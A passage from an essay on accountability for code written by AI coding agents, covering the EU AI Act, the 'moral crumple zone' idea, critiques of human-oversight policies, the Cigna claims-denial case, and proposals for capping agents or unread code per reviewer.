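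These duties were supposed to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Reviewing an agent's code is not on the list. The Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for and whom they could harm. Suppose a company has a coding agent write software that ranks job applicants. That software is high-risk, so a recruiter must be able to question and overrule its rankings, but Article 14 doesn't require the developer who merged the code to have understood it. Other articles require the company to manage risks, test the system and document it. Somebody may read the code as a result, but these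 articles don't require a line-by-line review.

The Act could still affect some of the measurements described earlier, because an AI system that monitors and evaluates employees can be high-risk. A company that used AI to score its developers' reading habits, for example, might have to arrange human oversight of the scores. But PxDx might fall outside the Act even if Cigna used it in Europe. Cigna says the system only applies rules written by people, and the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include such software.

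### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human, who had little control over it. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions suddenly had to take over. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and gave less attention to a design that had left them unprepared.

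An owner of agent-written code could end up in the same position. Suppose the library's management tells Ben to run ten agents and merge 40 changes a day, and one of the changes charges borrowers twice. The repository records Ben's approval but not who set the target, so it is easy to blame his carelessness, even though no one could have read 40 changes properly in a day.

The Cigna case shows that blame can extend beyond the person who signs. Doctors signed the refusals, but the patients sued the company, and the court's argument was about how the company had organised the decisions. Internal documents helped make this possible by showing the time spent per claim and the number of claims per doctor. Without such records, each refusal would have looked like one doctor's decision.

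The policy scholar Ben Green (2022) makes a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that require or recommend that people oversee the algorithms governments use. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, since they don't reliably recognise when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right. In his view, requiring oversight then does harm by making a flawed system look safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green would first require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then get a say in the decision.

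Green's argument fits Cigna well. The company defended itself in court by pointing out that doctors used the system, so their signatures helped to justify the process whether or not they had judged anything. In software, an "approved" mark on a pull request can help to justify the process to customers and auditors in the same way. But Green wrote about government decisions on matters such as benefits and prison sentences, where people often disagree about what the correct decision would be. The owner of code can at least run it, compare it with an older version and undo a change. Oversight may therefore work better for some software, plausibly including the Bun port.

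Another argument for naming an owner is that it does more good before the approval than after a failure, because someone with something to lose has a reason to change how the work is done. If Ben will get the call when the fee system fails at night, he may insist on changes of 50 lines instead of 500, ask for tests that include donated books, or run two agents instead of ten. If nobody in particular is responsible, nobody has much reason to slow the work down.

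This defence depends on Ben being allowed to make such demands. At the company in He and colleagues' study, engineers had to double their output, and human review became less common even though their names stayed on the changes. We can't tell from the records what would have happened without named owners, but naming them evidently didn't keep human review at its earlier level. Green's demand for evidence suggests a reasonable test. Before a company relies on an owner's signature, it should be able to show that owners with the same workload find planted faults and can explain what they approved. If they can't, it should reduce the workload or stop presenting the signature as a safeguard.

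### Would a cap on agents help?

A company could also limit how many agents one person may run. A cap of three would match what most of the experienced developers in Long and colleagues' interviews usually ran. A cap is easy to explain and fairly easy to enforce, and it would protect an owner whose manager wants them to run ten agents. Many countries have a similar rule for nurseries, limiting the number of children per adult.

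But the number of agents is a poor guide to how much a person has to judge. Suppose Ana has one agent rewriting the library's payment system, and it produces 1,800 lines an hour. At 300 lines an hour, she needs six hours to read an hour's output. Ben has eight agents that search the system's logs for errors. Together they propose one 30-line correction a day, which he can read in six minutes. A cap of three agents per person would stop Ben but not Ana. Researchers studying robots had the same problem.

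It is also unclear what counts as an agent. Sumner had up to 64 agents working on Bun but mostly dealt with four loops. A cap that counts only the sessions a person starts would miss the 20 others that one session can start. Counting every agent would discourage people from using a second agent to check the first, although that can make supervision easier.

Nurseries allow fewer children per adult when the children are babies, and a team could vary its cap on agents with the risk of the task. It might allow one agent at a time in the payment system and ten for searches that change nothing. Or it could limit the amount of unread work instead of the number of agents. For example, agents might have to stop whenever 500 lines of important code were waiting for the code's owner to read, which would take less than two hours at 300 lines an hour. That limit would stop Ana's agents after about 17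 minutes and would not stop Ben's.

An owner could get around this limit by approving code unread, just as a doctor could comply with a minimum of one minute per claim by waiting a minute before clicking. Because a limit can give people time to judge but can't make them use it, the team would still have to watch for approvals that were too fast and ask owners about a random sample of the changes they had approved. It could then allow more agents while owners answered well and fewer when their answers got worse.
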